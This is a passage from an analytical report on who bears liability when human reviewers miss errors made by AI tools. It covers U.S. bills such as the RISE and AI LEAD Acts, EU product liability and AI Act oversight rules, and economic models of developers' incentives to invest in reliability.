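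Under the RISE Act, the patient could not recover from the scan tool's developer in negligence or strict liability if the developer had published the tool's miss rate for small bleeds and met the other conditions, even if a safer design would have cost little. At common law, a warning can defeat a failure-to-warn claim but does not normally replace a reasonable safer design. The Act would let disclosure defeat both failure-to-warn and design claims, provided that a professional stood between the tool and the patient. In the earlier example of a $9 million injury and a radiologist with only $1 million, the patient received $4 million or $9 million depending on the state. If the developer were immune, the patient would receive $1 million, unless the hospital was also liable.

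The immunity does not expressly depend on whether the professional checked anything, but the definition of a learned professional includes someone who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools, including artificial intelligence products". A patient could argue that a radiologist who signed 30 drafts with one click exercised no judgment, and so was not a learned professional on that occasion. If a court agreed, the developer would lose its immunity in the cases where review had failed most completely. A court could equally read the phrase as describing what members of a profession generally do. The drafters should have settled this, because large sums would depend on it.

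### Reasons, objections and status

Lummis argues for the bill on the grounds that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. She denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity" and presents disclosure as a condition of protection (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). Professionals would keep their existing duty to verify the output and would be "ultimately responsible" for their advice.

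The disclosure requirement is attractive because a radiologist who knows which bleeds the tool misses is more likely to find them, and at present a hospital may never see the developer's test results. The shield is the weak part of the bargain. A professional can be responsible for a decision without being the only person responsible for it, and in the experiments with doctors, competent people who knew that a tool could be wrong still accepted many of its mistakes.

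VentureBeat reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill but had three reservations. He worried that a company could keep its specifications secret by accepting liability, that thirty days might be too long to wait for an update in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much in the name of intellectual property. His reservations concern how much the public would learn and do not address the injured patient's position.

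The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants Congress to reject the bill. Its *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* argues that the bill is a disguised moratorium that would stop states from passing and enforcing their own laws. That overstates the bill's reach, since it would override state law only on claims for which a developer is immune. The objection is correct for those claims, because a state could no longer require developers to pay for errors their professional users miss.

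AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction, and Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed no further progress as of 3 August 2026. The bill's proposed effective date, 1 December 2025, has passed. The bill will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

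### Europe's rule on third parties

The developer's argument fails under European product liability law. Under Article 13(1) of the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced or disallowed when a product defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

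In the patient's claim, the radiologist counts as a third party and overlooking a bleed counts as an omission. If the tool was defective and the defect contributed to the brain damage, the developer owes the patient full compensation, even if the radiologist was twice as much to blame. The directive does not change national rules on contribution, so the developer may try to recover part of the money from the hospital or the radiologist, but it bears the risk that they cannot pay. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only 33 per cent of the compensatory damages, and the victims bore the risk that the driver could not pay the rest.

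The 1985 directive that this one replaces had almost the same rule. But the new directive expressly includes software among products, and its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles) treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. European patients will therefore not have to argue, as Americans do, over whether a diagnostic tool counts as a product.

Article 13(2) allows compensation to be reduced for the fault of the injured person or somebody for whom that person is responsible. A patient is not responsible for the hospital's radiologist, so the radiologist's fault would not reduce the patient's compensation under this provision. But a driver hurt while supervising a self-steering car is both the reviewer and the victim, and could lose some or all of the compensation if at fault.

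The developer still has two defences. It can deny that the tool was defective. Its instructions to check every draft may help here, because a court deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect considers how the product was presented and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. The developer can also deny that the defect contributed to the harm, for example because the radiologist would have ignored a correct draft too.

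The outcome is less clear if the radiologist recognises the bleed and recklessly signs the wrong draft anyway. An American court would probably release the developer. The directive's recitals, however, give the example of a manufacturer that remains fully liable when a hacker deliberately exploits a security flaw in its product. By that reasoning, a radiologist's recklessness probably should not release the developer either, though national courts will still decide whether the defect was a cause of the harm.

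Claimants should also find it easier to prove their case than in most American courts. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes how the directive gives claimants access to evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some circumstances, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The developer can rebut those presumptions, but it cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

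### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data not used professionally. Financial loss that does not result from such damage is not enough by itself, and neither is discrimination or a breach of privacy.

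The patient in the scan case can therefore claim under the directive, and so could someone hit by a self-driving car. The directive does not cover a borrower who loses a loan because of a wrong credit score, a job applicant whom a screening tool wrongly rejects, or a hospital that pays extra staff to correct the scan tool's mistakes. They need another basis for a claim, such as negligence, contract, data protection or discrimination law, where Article 13 does not help them.

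Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is also exempt. If a hospital builds a diagnostic product on such software, the patient's claim is against whoever supplied that product commercially.

### The directive that Brussels gave up

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022, a companion law for people who must prove fault, would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems. In some circumstances, it would also have let a court presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one.

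Recital 15 excluded many cases of human review from the directive. The directive would have covered damage caused by an AI system's output through somebody's fault, but not damage that followed from a human assessment and act or omission when the system had only supplied information or advice that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that such damage could be traced to a human being, so causation would be no harder to prove than in a case without AI.

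The recital's reasoning is weak because it covers only the nearest human cause. A family can easily trace a wrong discharge to the doctor who signed the form. It is harder to trace it back to a low risk score and the developer's choice of training data, and the doctor's involvement adds to the difficulty because the family must also prove that the score changed the doctor's mind.

Under the exclusion, a patient could still have sued the developer under ordinary national law, but without the new presumptions. The exclusion might also have been hard to apply to the scan tool, whose draft is supposed to reach the treating doctor unless the radiologist changes it. It is unclear whether a draft that a radiologist signs after a glance is merely "advice" or the output that caused the damage.

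The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer finds no proposed replacement. Where the Product Liability Directive does not apply, liability still depends on national rules on fault and causation, which differ from country to country.

### Oversight as a shared duty

The EU's AI Act divides the work of oversight between developer and deployer in a way that a court could use, though it does not itself award damages to injured patients. Article 14 requires the developer (which the Act calls the "provider") to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The developer must also build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions for use and assign competent reviewers.

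A developer cannot meet its obligation by writing "a human must check this" in the manual. Bauer calls Article 14 a capability standard because it requires that a person be able to override the system, not just be present. Regulators will find this hard to inspect, because they can see that a hospital named a reviewer and ran a course, but not whether the reviewer can still find a bleed that the tool has missed.

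Article 14 also requires the developer to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions. A developer covered by this article can hardly claim that it did not foresee this bias. But the duty is modest, because awareness of the bias may do little to prevent it. Bauer cites a trial by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

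A breach of the AI Act could help a patient sue under the Product Liability Directive. Article 10 of the directive requires courts to presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A patient could argue that Article 14 of the AI Act is such a requirement. If the scan tool's worklist let radiologists sign 30 drafts without opening an image, the burden of proof might then shift from the patient to the developer, who would have to show that the product was not defective. The hospital's failure to train its radiologists under Article 26 would not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although it would strengthen the developer's claim for contribution from the hospital.

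That combination is not available yet. The oversight duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were originally due on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. For more than a year, the directive's liability rules will apply to new AI products whose developers do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

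### California closes one excuse

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, appears to refuse developers a shield. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

However, the statute deals with the excuse that the AI acted by itself, not the argument that a human reviewer was at fault. AB 316 expressly preserves other defences and allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. The scan tool's developer could still argue to a California jury that the radiologist should have caught the bleed. Whether that relieved the developer of liability would depend on the common-law rules that the *Ortiz* court applied to the truck driver who did not brake.

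AB 316 might still help a patient in marginal cases. Suppose the tool keeps learning after installation and develops a new blind spot. The developer could not argue that the tool acted on its own, but it could present evidence that nobody could have foreseen the blind spot. A lawyer could often describe the same facts either way, and courts have not yet said how to tell the two arguments apart.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wants states to go further. Its model bill, published in July, would also bar the defence that an AI model "acted on its own", void contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability to somebody else, and make human control mechanisms one factor in deciding whether a model is defective. The bill is a template for legislators and has no legal force.

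### The AI LEAD Act

The main U.S. federal bill against the shield is the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*, or AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), from Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, or a defective condition that makes a product unreasonably dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for such a defect, even if they had taken all possible care.

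Several clauses bear on human review, although the term does not appear. The strict liability claim covers a product that is dangerous when people use it "or misuse" it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A hospital whose radiologists sign drafts without opening the scans is misusing the tool, and a developer can foresee that some radiologists will do this. The claimant must show that the defect was "a proximate cause" of the harm, so the radiologist's conduct can be another. By contrast, a deployer that intentionally misuses a product is liable as a developer only if the misuse is "the proximate cause".

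The AI LEAD Act would often remove the hospital from the federal lawsuit. If the developer is in the case and can pay, a judge would have to dismiss a deployer that has neither substantially modified the product nor intentionally misused it. A radiologist who overlooks a bleed does neither. The patient could probably still bring a malpractice claim under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict. The developer would remain the main defendant in the federal case, whereas the RISE Act would leave the patient with only the professional to sue.

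Developers would also lose some of the protection their contracts give them. Terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm from the product would be unenforceable, including those between a developer and a deployer. For example, a clause capping the developer's liability at a year's fees of $200,000 would probably be unreasonable if a patient had won $5 million. The provision for harm that both companies contributed to is badly drafted. Under it, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole sum, not a portion of it, so a judge would have to decide which part of the phrase to follow.

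*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) supports the bill by arguing that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and AI should be no different. Bexis objected in December 2025 that the bill's findings rely on chatbot cases in which no court had yet decided who was liable. The objection has some force for chatbots but less for a scan tool, because the bill mostly applies product liability rules that courts have used for decades. According to Steptoe, this bill too had not advanced beyond introduction by August 2026.

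### Other plans in Congress

Several drafts from 2026 would change the law that courts apply when they consider human review. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. A developer that expects reviewers to miss 30 per cent of its tool's errors would struggle to meet that duty with a review requirement alone. But a federal policy framework from the same year, as The Fulcrum summarises it, would have Congress excuse developers when a third party misuses their tools. Under that framework, a developer's liability for errors that reviewers miss would depend on whether careless review counts as misuse.

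In October Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill that Targeted News Service calls the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). A developer could then no longer defend itself by showing that it had reasonably relied on human supervisors, although it might still dispute causation.

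The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". That position is hard to reconcile with excusing developers for what third parties do. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have been working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, create a power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the bill could override AB 316.

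Other bills would require or protect review without specifying who is liable when it fails. Steptoe lists one under which a Medicare Advantage plan could not refuse treatment based on AI output unless a physician reviewed the decision and attested to using independent medical judgment. The Right to Override Act would protect health professionals who reject an AI tool's advice, including from retaliation. A developer could cite the physician's attestation as evidence that the physician, not the tool, made the decision, but it would be weak evidence if the plan gave its physicians a minute for each case.

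### Software that a clinician can check

Human review can also exempt a product or decision from a regulation. The best-known American example is clinical decision support software, which Congress exempted in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that meets the exemption's conditions is not a medical device, so its developer does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

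The software must display or analyse medical information and support a health care professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, but it must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on it.

The scan tool can't qualify for the exemption because it analyses images, however carefully radiologists check it. The tool that estimates whether emergency patients can safely go home might qualify if doctors could see which facts produced each estimate and had time to consider them. A tool that gave only a score with no explanation would be much harder to exempt.

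The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in revised guidance in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes sense for the developer, since adding a worse option would help nobody. It also means that more doctors will see a single answer, which is easier to accept than to question when no alternatives are shown.

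The exemption has no provision on liability, so a patient can still sue the developer of exempt software. That developer may have less protection from lawsuits than one whose product went through the FDA's most demanding approval process. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that such approval blocks many state-law claims over a device's design and warnings. Few AI tools have gone through that process, so this disadvantage is mostly theoretical. But a developer that calls its software exempt asserts that clinicians can check the basis of the software's advice, and a patient's lawyer will use that assertion against the developer if they can't.

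### When a human takes a decision outside the rules

California's privacy regulations work in a similar way for lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Their rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A business can avoid these rules by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

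The state's employment discrimination regulations, in force since October 2025, by contrast cover both systems that make employment decisions and systems that only facilitate human ones. An employer whose recruiters carefully study every Workday rating might escape the privacy rules on automated decisions but still be covered by the discrimination rules. This broader coverage is better for catching errors that reviewers share with the machine, because a recruiter who understands a biased rating may still follow it.

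Article 22 of the EU's GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so human involvement can take a decision outside it. Official guidance requires meaningful involvement by a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. The *SCHUFA* ruling showed that a lender's formal say may not be enough. Where the article permits a fully automated decision under a contract or with consent, the person affected can demand human intervention afterward.

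The European Commission takes the same position on the AI Act. Bauer reports that under its draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, a developer could not avoid that category by adding a human reviewer who cannot actually overturn the output.

Staying outside these rules does not make a developer immune. In a later lawsuit, the rules mainly affect the evidence. A lender that avoids California's rules by stating that a trained officer analyses every score has in effect accepted the first step of the shield argument, that someone other than the developer had to check the score. That helps the developer against the lender, but not much against the borrower, who can reply that the score and the officer's check both caused the wrong refusal.

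### Utah takes the reviewer away in stages

A pilot in Utah reduces human review on a schedule. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new prescriptions for a short list of topical acne treatments without a doctor's visit. In a hypothetical schedule of this kind, a physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check only a sample.

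On that schedule, each stage would leave Nolla with a weaker shield argument. If the system prescribes an unsuitable cream to patient 60, a physician has approved it, and Nolla can argue that the physician shares the blame. By patient 300, the physician reviews prescriptions only after they are issued, so a competent check might shorten the harm but could not prevent the first application. For patient 5,000 there may be no check at all, and a physician who never saw the prescription can hardly have caused the injury by failing to correct it.

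The state's approval does not decide who pays when the AI makes a mistake. Utah runs such pilots through agreements that temporarily relax its own rules or penalties, which does not by itself cancel a patient's claim. Utah's consumer protection law also prevents a company from blaming generative AI for a violation. Doctronic, whose AI already renews prescriptions in an earlier Utah pilot, bought malpractice insurance covering the AI, which suggests that the company expects to be held responsible for some of the AI's mistakes. No Utah court has yet ruled on how to divide liability for a patient's claim between such a company and its supervising physicians.

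## How liability for missed errors changes what developers spend on reliability

A developer decides how much to spend on reliability before its tool hurts anyone, so the rules on who pays for missed errors can change how many errors occur. One argument against shielding developers relies on this.

1. Making an AI system more reliable costs money.
2. A developer spends that money only to avoid losses that it will bear itself.
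3. A review requirement moves those losses to somebody else.
4. So a review requirement makes developers spend less on reliability.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that when several parties can each reduce a risk, a party that faces no liability tends to invest too little in reducing it. The book criticizes current law for exposing the supervisor who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

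The premise about cost is mostly right, but the other two are less secure. Further improvements in reliability also tend to cost more than earlier ones. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that the cost of accidents falls as b/n^β, where b is a constant, n is the amount of safety training data and β measures how easily the system learns from it. If β is 0.5, halving that cost takes four times as much data, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original amount.

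### Ten million dollars to halve the errors

In the scan case, 300 of the tool's errors reach patients in every 100,000 scans. Suppose that each one causes $100,000 of harm, or $30 million in all, and that the developer could halve the tool's errors by spending $10 million. If radiologists still catch 70 per cent of the errors, uncaught errors fall to 150 and patients suffer $15 million less harm, so the improvement is worth more than it costs.

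A developer that bears all the losses would make the improvement and come out $5 million ahead. A developer that bears 33 per cent, Tesla's share of the fault in *Benavides*, would have to spend $10 million to save $4.95 million, so it would not make the improvement. A developer that bears none of the losses would not make it either.

A developer that bears a share s of the losses generally makes an improvement only if s × (harm prevented) exceeds the cost. Here s must be more than two-thirds, but a smaller share can still justify cheap improvements. For example, a $2 million redesign of the review screen that raised the catch rate from 70 to 80 per cent would prevent 100 uncaught errors and $10 million of harm. A developer with a 33 per cent share would save $3.3 million, so it would go ahead.

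A developer's incentive to invest in reliability depends on the share of losses it finally pays, which may differ from the percentage of fault the jury assigns. In the earlier example of a radiologist with only $1 million, joint liability left the developer paying $8 million of a $9 million award. A developer that expected to pay eight-ninths of every loss would save $13.3 million by halving the errors, so it would invest. But if only half of the injured patients sued, even a fully liable developer would save just $7.5 million and would not invest.

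Not investing can also be the right decision. The table shows how much the same $10 million improvement achieves at different catch rates.

| Catch rate | Uncaught errors | Harm prevented | Saving to a developer with a 33% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 70% | Fall from 300 to 150 | $15m | $4.95m |
| Stays at 90% | Fall from 100 to 50 | $5m | $1.65m |
| Falls from 70% to 50% | Fall from 300 to 250 | $5m | $1.65m |

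If radiologists catch 90 per cent of the errors, even a fully liable developer should not spend the $10 million, because the improvement costs twice the harm it prevents. The same is true if greater reliability makes radiologists less watchful and the catch rate drops to 50 per cent. A court deciding whether a developer should have spent more therefore needs to estimate how reviewers would have behaved with the better tool.

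### How much of the loss moves

Courts seldom treat a reviewer's ordinary lapse as a superseding cause, so a review requirement usually reduces the developer's share of the losses without removing it. That reduction can be enough to make a developer forgo an improvement in reliability, as in the example of the developer who bears 33 per cent of the losses.

It may also be cheaper for a developer to shift losses to others than to prevent them. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warns that even under a negligence standard, developers might invest in boilerplate warnings instead of accuracy. If a prominent instruction to check every draft led juries to cut the developer's share from 100 to 33 per cent, the developer would owe $9.9 million of the $30 million, and would have paid only to write the instruction. The $10 million improvement would then cost more than the liability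 it could remove.

An experiment on how people assign fault suggests that a company might expect some of this help. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American adults to act as jurors in stories where generative AI had contributed to an accident, such as a fake kidnapping or a loss of data. About 36 per cent put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then told all participants that an AI system cannot be legally at fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the company that deployed it, the user and the victim. Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the user or the victim in between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

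A radiologist with a professional duty to check is in a different position from these users. Still, a company has less reason to improve its machine if it expects jurors to blame somebody else for part of what the machine did.

### Would buyers pay for a better tool?

Developers can also earn more by making their tools more reliable, which the premise that they spend only to avoid losses ignores. If hospitals have to pay for all 300 uncaught errors, it would be worth paying up to $15 million more for a tool that makes half as many. A developer that could charge them an extra $12 million would spend the $10 million even if it had no liability.

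Hay and Spier (2005) prove a general version of this result in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*. In their model, a manufacturer chooses how much to spend on safety, a customer chooses how carefully to use the product, and both choices affect the chance that the product injures a third party. If the customer can see how safe the product is and can pay for any harm, holding only the customer liable is best. The customer then takes proper care and pays extra for the right safety features, which competing manufacturers supply.

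Tsoy reaches a less optimistic conclusion about AI. One company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, which bear all the costs of accidents. The supplier invests in safety first and then bargains with each business over its fee. It has a reason to invest, because a safer model is worth more to its customers, but it collects only part of the extra value. The formulas imply that with subscription fees, a supplier with half the bargaining power may gather only a quarter as much safety data as would maximise the industry's total profit. (This assumes that the businesses also do some safety training of their own, and that ρ, which measures how well the supplier's data suit their tasks, is 0.5.)

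Tsoy finds similar results when the supplier is also liable, which suggests that how the law divides liability matters less when fees can adjust. But Tsoy models only routine errors and assumes that the businesses know how much their supplier has invested when they negotiate.

Reputation also gives developers a reason to spend on reliability. Hospitals talk to each other, and a tool known for missing bleeds will lose sales. But a review requirement may weaken this pressure, because the radiologist signs the report and is likely to take much of the public blame.

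A hospital can also learn about the tool from review. If its software records corrections, the hospital knows that radiologists corrected 700 drafts, but not whether they caught 70 per cent of 1,000 errors or 90 per cent of about 780. To find out, it would need experts to reread a sample of the approved scans. A large hospital group could do this before renewing its contract, but a small clinic probably couldn't.

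### When buyers cannot see the accuracy

In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) study a developer whose spending on accuracy is hidden. An expert, such as a surgeon, chooses between a safe treatment and a risky operation. The operation is worth V more to the surgeon than the safe treatment. But conditions are bad with probability q, in which case the operation harms the patient by H and the surgeon's reputation by d. The main analysis concerns high-risk activities, where q(H + d) is greater than V, so operating without more information would be a mistake.

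The surgeon can buy advice from an AI system. With probability p, the system has sound information and gives the right answer. Otherwise it hallucinates and is right half the time, so its advice is right with probability (1 + p)/2 overall. Everyone knows the technology's baseline accuracy, p₀, but only the developer knows whether it has spent money to raise p above p₀. The surgeon can check the advice at a cost of k. A check exposes a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm.

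If the law makes the expert liable, the expert uses the AI well. An expert ignores a very inaccurate system, trusts a very accurate one without checking, and may check one in between. Checking is worthwhile only if it is effective enough for its cost, which in the model means

m/k ≥ q(H + d) / (V[q(H + d) − V]).

The developer spends nothing on accuracy because it owes no damages and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. The incentive argument for liability applies in full in this case.

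A developer that is liable for harm that follows from its system's advice invests in accuracy until a further gain costs as much as it saves in expected damages. When experts do not check the advice, each unit of accuracy saves the developer qH/2. The saving depends on q because only bad conditions cause harm, and it is halved because a hallucinating system recommends the operation half the time. When experts check, the saving is (1 − m)qH/2, because the developer pays damages only for hallucinations that the check misses.

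For example, if q is 0.3 and H is $100,000, raising accuracy by one percentage point saves the developer $150 per use if no one checks the output, but only $45 if checks expose 70 per cent of hallucinations. A developer that bears a third of the liability saves $50 or $15 respectively, so it invests less in either case.

### Which rule works better?

Developer liability also has a drawback, because experts who don't pay for the harm may take too little care. Experts with little reputation to lose (qd below V) follow every favourable recommendation without checking it.

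Proposition 1 shows that developer liability can also make experts too cautious when they have more to lose (qd above V). If checking is easy and effective enough, these experts sometimes buy and check systems that a liable expert would sensibly ignore. Otherwise, they may refuse a system that a liable expert would have used and checked, because they know they will not check it and fear for their reputation if it is wrong.

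Proposition 2 compares expert liability with developer liability by the two parties' combined profits, which equal social welfare here because victims receive full compensation. Making the expert liable can be strictly better only if checking is worthwhile and baseline accuracy falls in the middle range where a liable expert would check. Once baseline accuracy is high enough, making the developer liable is always better, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

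The paper's illustration uses V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. With its cost function, these values imply that developer liability becomes better than expert liability at a baseline p₀ of about 0.65, where the unimproved system is right about 83 per cent of the time. At that point, harm occurs in about 3.6 per cent of cases under developer liability, because nobody checks, compared with 1 per cent under expert liability. The two rules are equally good there only because developer liability also leads to successful operations in about 62 per cent of cases instead of 48. Anyone who thinks the model gives injuries too little weight compared with missed operations would want the expert to stay liable until the baseline is higher.

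The choice between liability rules is simpler for low-risk activities, where the expert should go ahead even without advice. De Chiara and colleagues find that experts take the same care under either rule in these cases, but only developer liability gives the developer a reason to invest in reliability.

### Better reviewers, less accurate systems

According to Proposition 3, improving the expert's ability to catch hallucinations can inefficiently reduce the system's accuracy. A liable developer might have a choice between selling an accurate system that experts trust and a less accurate one that they check. As experts get better at checking, the less accurate system costs the developer less in damages, so the developer may switch to it.

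Some reduction in spending is sensible, as in the scan example with a catch rate of 90 per cent. A reduction is inefficient when the more accurate system would have been better for the developer and the experts together. The developer counts its own damages and development costs, but ignores what the experts spend on checking and what they lose when they turn down operations that would have succeeded. If buyers could see the system's accuracy, they could pay the developer to take their costs into account.

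Under Proposition 3, greater concern for reputation can also lower accuracy, because experts then refuse to use a system below a certain standard. If meeting that standard would cost the developer more than it saves in damages, buyers know that the developer will not meet it, and the developer gives up on improving the system. The proposition also implies that a better baseline technology can lower combined profits, because experts may stop checking while it is still worthwhile.

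The model leaves out the prevalence effect because it treats m as fixed, so the system's accuracy affects whether experts check but not how well they check. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) pay more attention to human effort in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an organisation can give a decision to an AI system or to a person, who must make an effort to learn which option is best. An organisation that needs this effort may give the person more authority and may deliberately invest less in the AI's reliability.

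The scan tool could present the same choice. If a tool makes 1,000 errors and radiologists catch 90 per cent of them, they miss 100. If a more reliable tool makes 500 errors but radiologists catch only half, they miss 250, so the less reliable tool is safer. But it would be strange to design a medical tool to make mistakes just to keep doctors alert. The hospital could instead mix test scans with known answers into the radiologists' work.

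### How far the result depends on secrecy

The finding that a shielded developer spends nothing on accuracy rests on strong assumptions. In the model, a developer with no competitors makes a single sale, so it has no future sales to lose, and buyers never learn anything about its spending. In practice, hospitals renew contracts, compare products and sometimes run trials, so a shielded developer would probably spend something on accuracy. The model also assumes that both sides can pay any damages in full and that injured people always receive them.

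De Chiara and colleagues also show that if buyers can observe a system's accuracy, making the expert liable produces both the right investment and the right amount of checking, much as in Hay and Spier. The incentive argument therefore depends mainly on whether buyers can judge a system's reliability before they pay for it.

A developer that cannot show buyers how accurate its system is could promise to pay for its errors. In 2023 Microsoft said it would protect paying customers from copyright claims over material its AI software generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to avoiding infringement. A scan-tool developer could offer to pay for missed bleeds, and hospitals could reasonably take the offer as evidence that the tool finds most of them. Bauer models penalty clauses that would prove a firm's human backup is real. For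 these to work, courts would have to enforce penalties larger than the client's loss for that purpose, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted this.

### Rules meant to keep both sides careful

Making the developer bear the full cost of missed errors would give it more reason to improve reliability, but would leave hospitals with less reason to check the tool's work. If hospitals owed nothing for missed errors and their radiologists stopped checking, all 1,000 of the scan tool's errors would reach patients and cause $100 million of harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the deployer's decision to check. A firm verifies an AI system's work only if doing so costs less than its verification budget, which depends partly on liability. The cheapest option may be to use a second AI system as the checker, but one with the same design as the first is likely to have the same blind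 spots.

Dividing damages by percentage gives both sides some reason to be careful, but not enough to make every worthwhile improvement. A negligence rule can do better because a party that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If the hospital checks properly and the developer skips a reasonable $10 million improvement, only the developer is at fault. It could owe the whole $15 million that the improvement would have saved, so it has a reason to invest.

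Each patient must show that the improvement would probably have prevented their own injury. An improvement that removes half of the errors does not meet this standard, because it gives each patient only an even chance. Unlike most products, though, software can be retested on the same case. If the developer has since built the better version, an expert can run it on the patient's scan and see whether it finds the bleed.

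De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which an expert who skips the check pays for the harm, while an expert who checks can pass the liability to the developer. In the scan case, the hospital would pay if nobody reviewed the draft, and the developer would pay if a radiologist reviewed it properly and still missed the bleed. This almost reverses the shield argument, since proof of a proper check would make the developer liable instead of releasing it.

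Under Proposition 4, this option leaves little reason to make experts liable in every case. If courts can verify that a check took place, ordinary expert liability can be strictly better than both kinds of developer liability only when checking is worthwhile, baseline accuracy is in the middle range, experts have little reputation to lose, and courts cannot verify what the check found.

Under conditional liability, a developer is no longer liable once its system becomes so accurate that experts stop checking it, so the developer has no reason to improve it further. Unconditional developer liability is better at that stage.

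The rule can also encourage checks whose only purpose is to move liability from the expert to the developer. Suppose that 1 per cent of an AI system's favourable recommendations are hallucinations that each lead to $100,000 of harm, and that the expert will follow the recommendations whatever the check finds. In the model, the expert remains liable for the hallucinations that the check exposes, and the developer is liable for those it misses. A check that exposes 70 per cent of hallucinations therefore moves $300 of expected liability per use, while one that exposes 10 per cent moves $900, so the expert gains more from the less effective check.

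A court could reduce this problem by requiring proof of a competent check. The scan tool's logs could show whether the radiologist opened the images and for how long, but not how carefully they looked. The developer keeps those logs, so the rule should also prevent it from deleting evidence that would make it liable.

Hay and Spier favour what they call residual-manufacturer liability, under which the manufacturer pays for any harm the user can't. This gives the manufacturer a reason to build a safer product while still holding the user liable first. But they show that the rule can drive away harmless customers when others are dangerous. In their example, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 customers, 99 cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If the manufacturer pays for the harm, it must charge everyone $13 to cover its average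 cost. The 99 harmless customers leave, the price rises to $310, and only the dangerous customer still buys.

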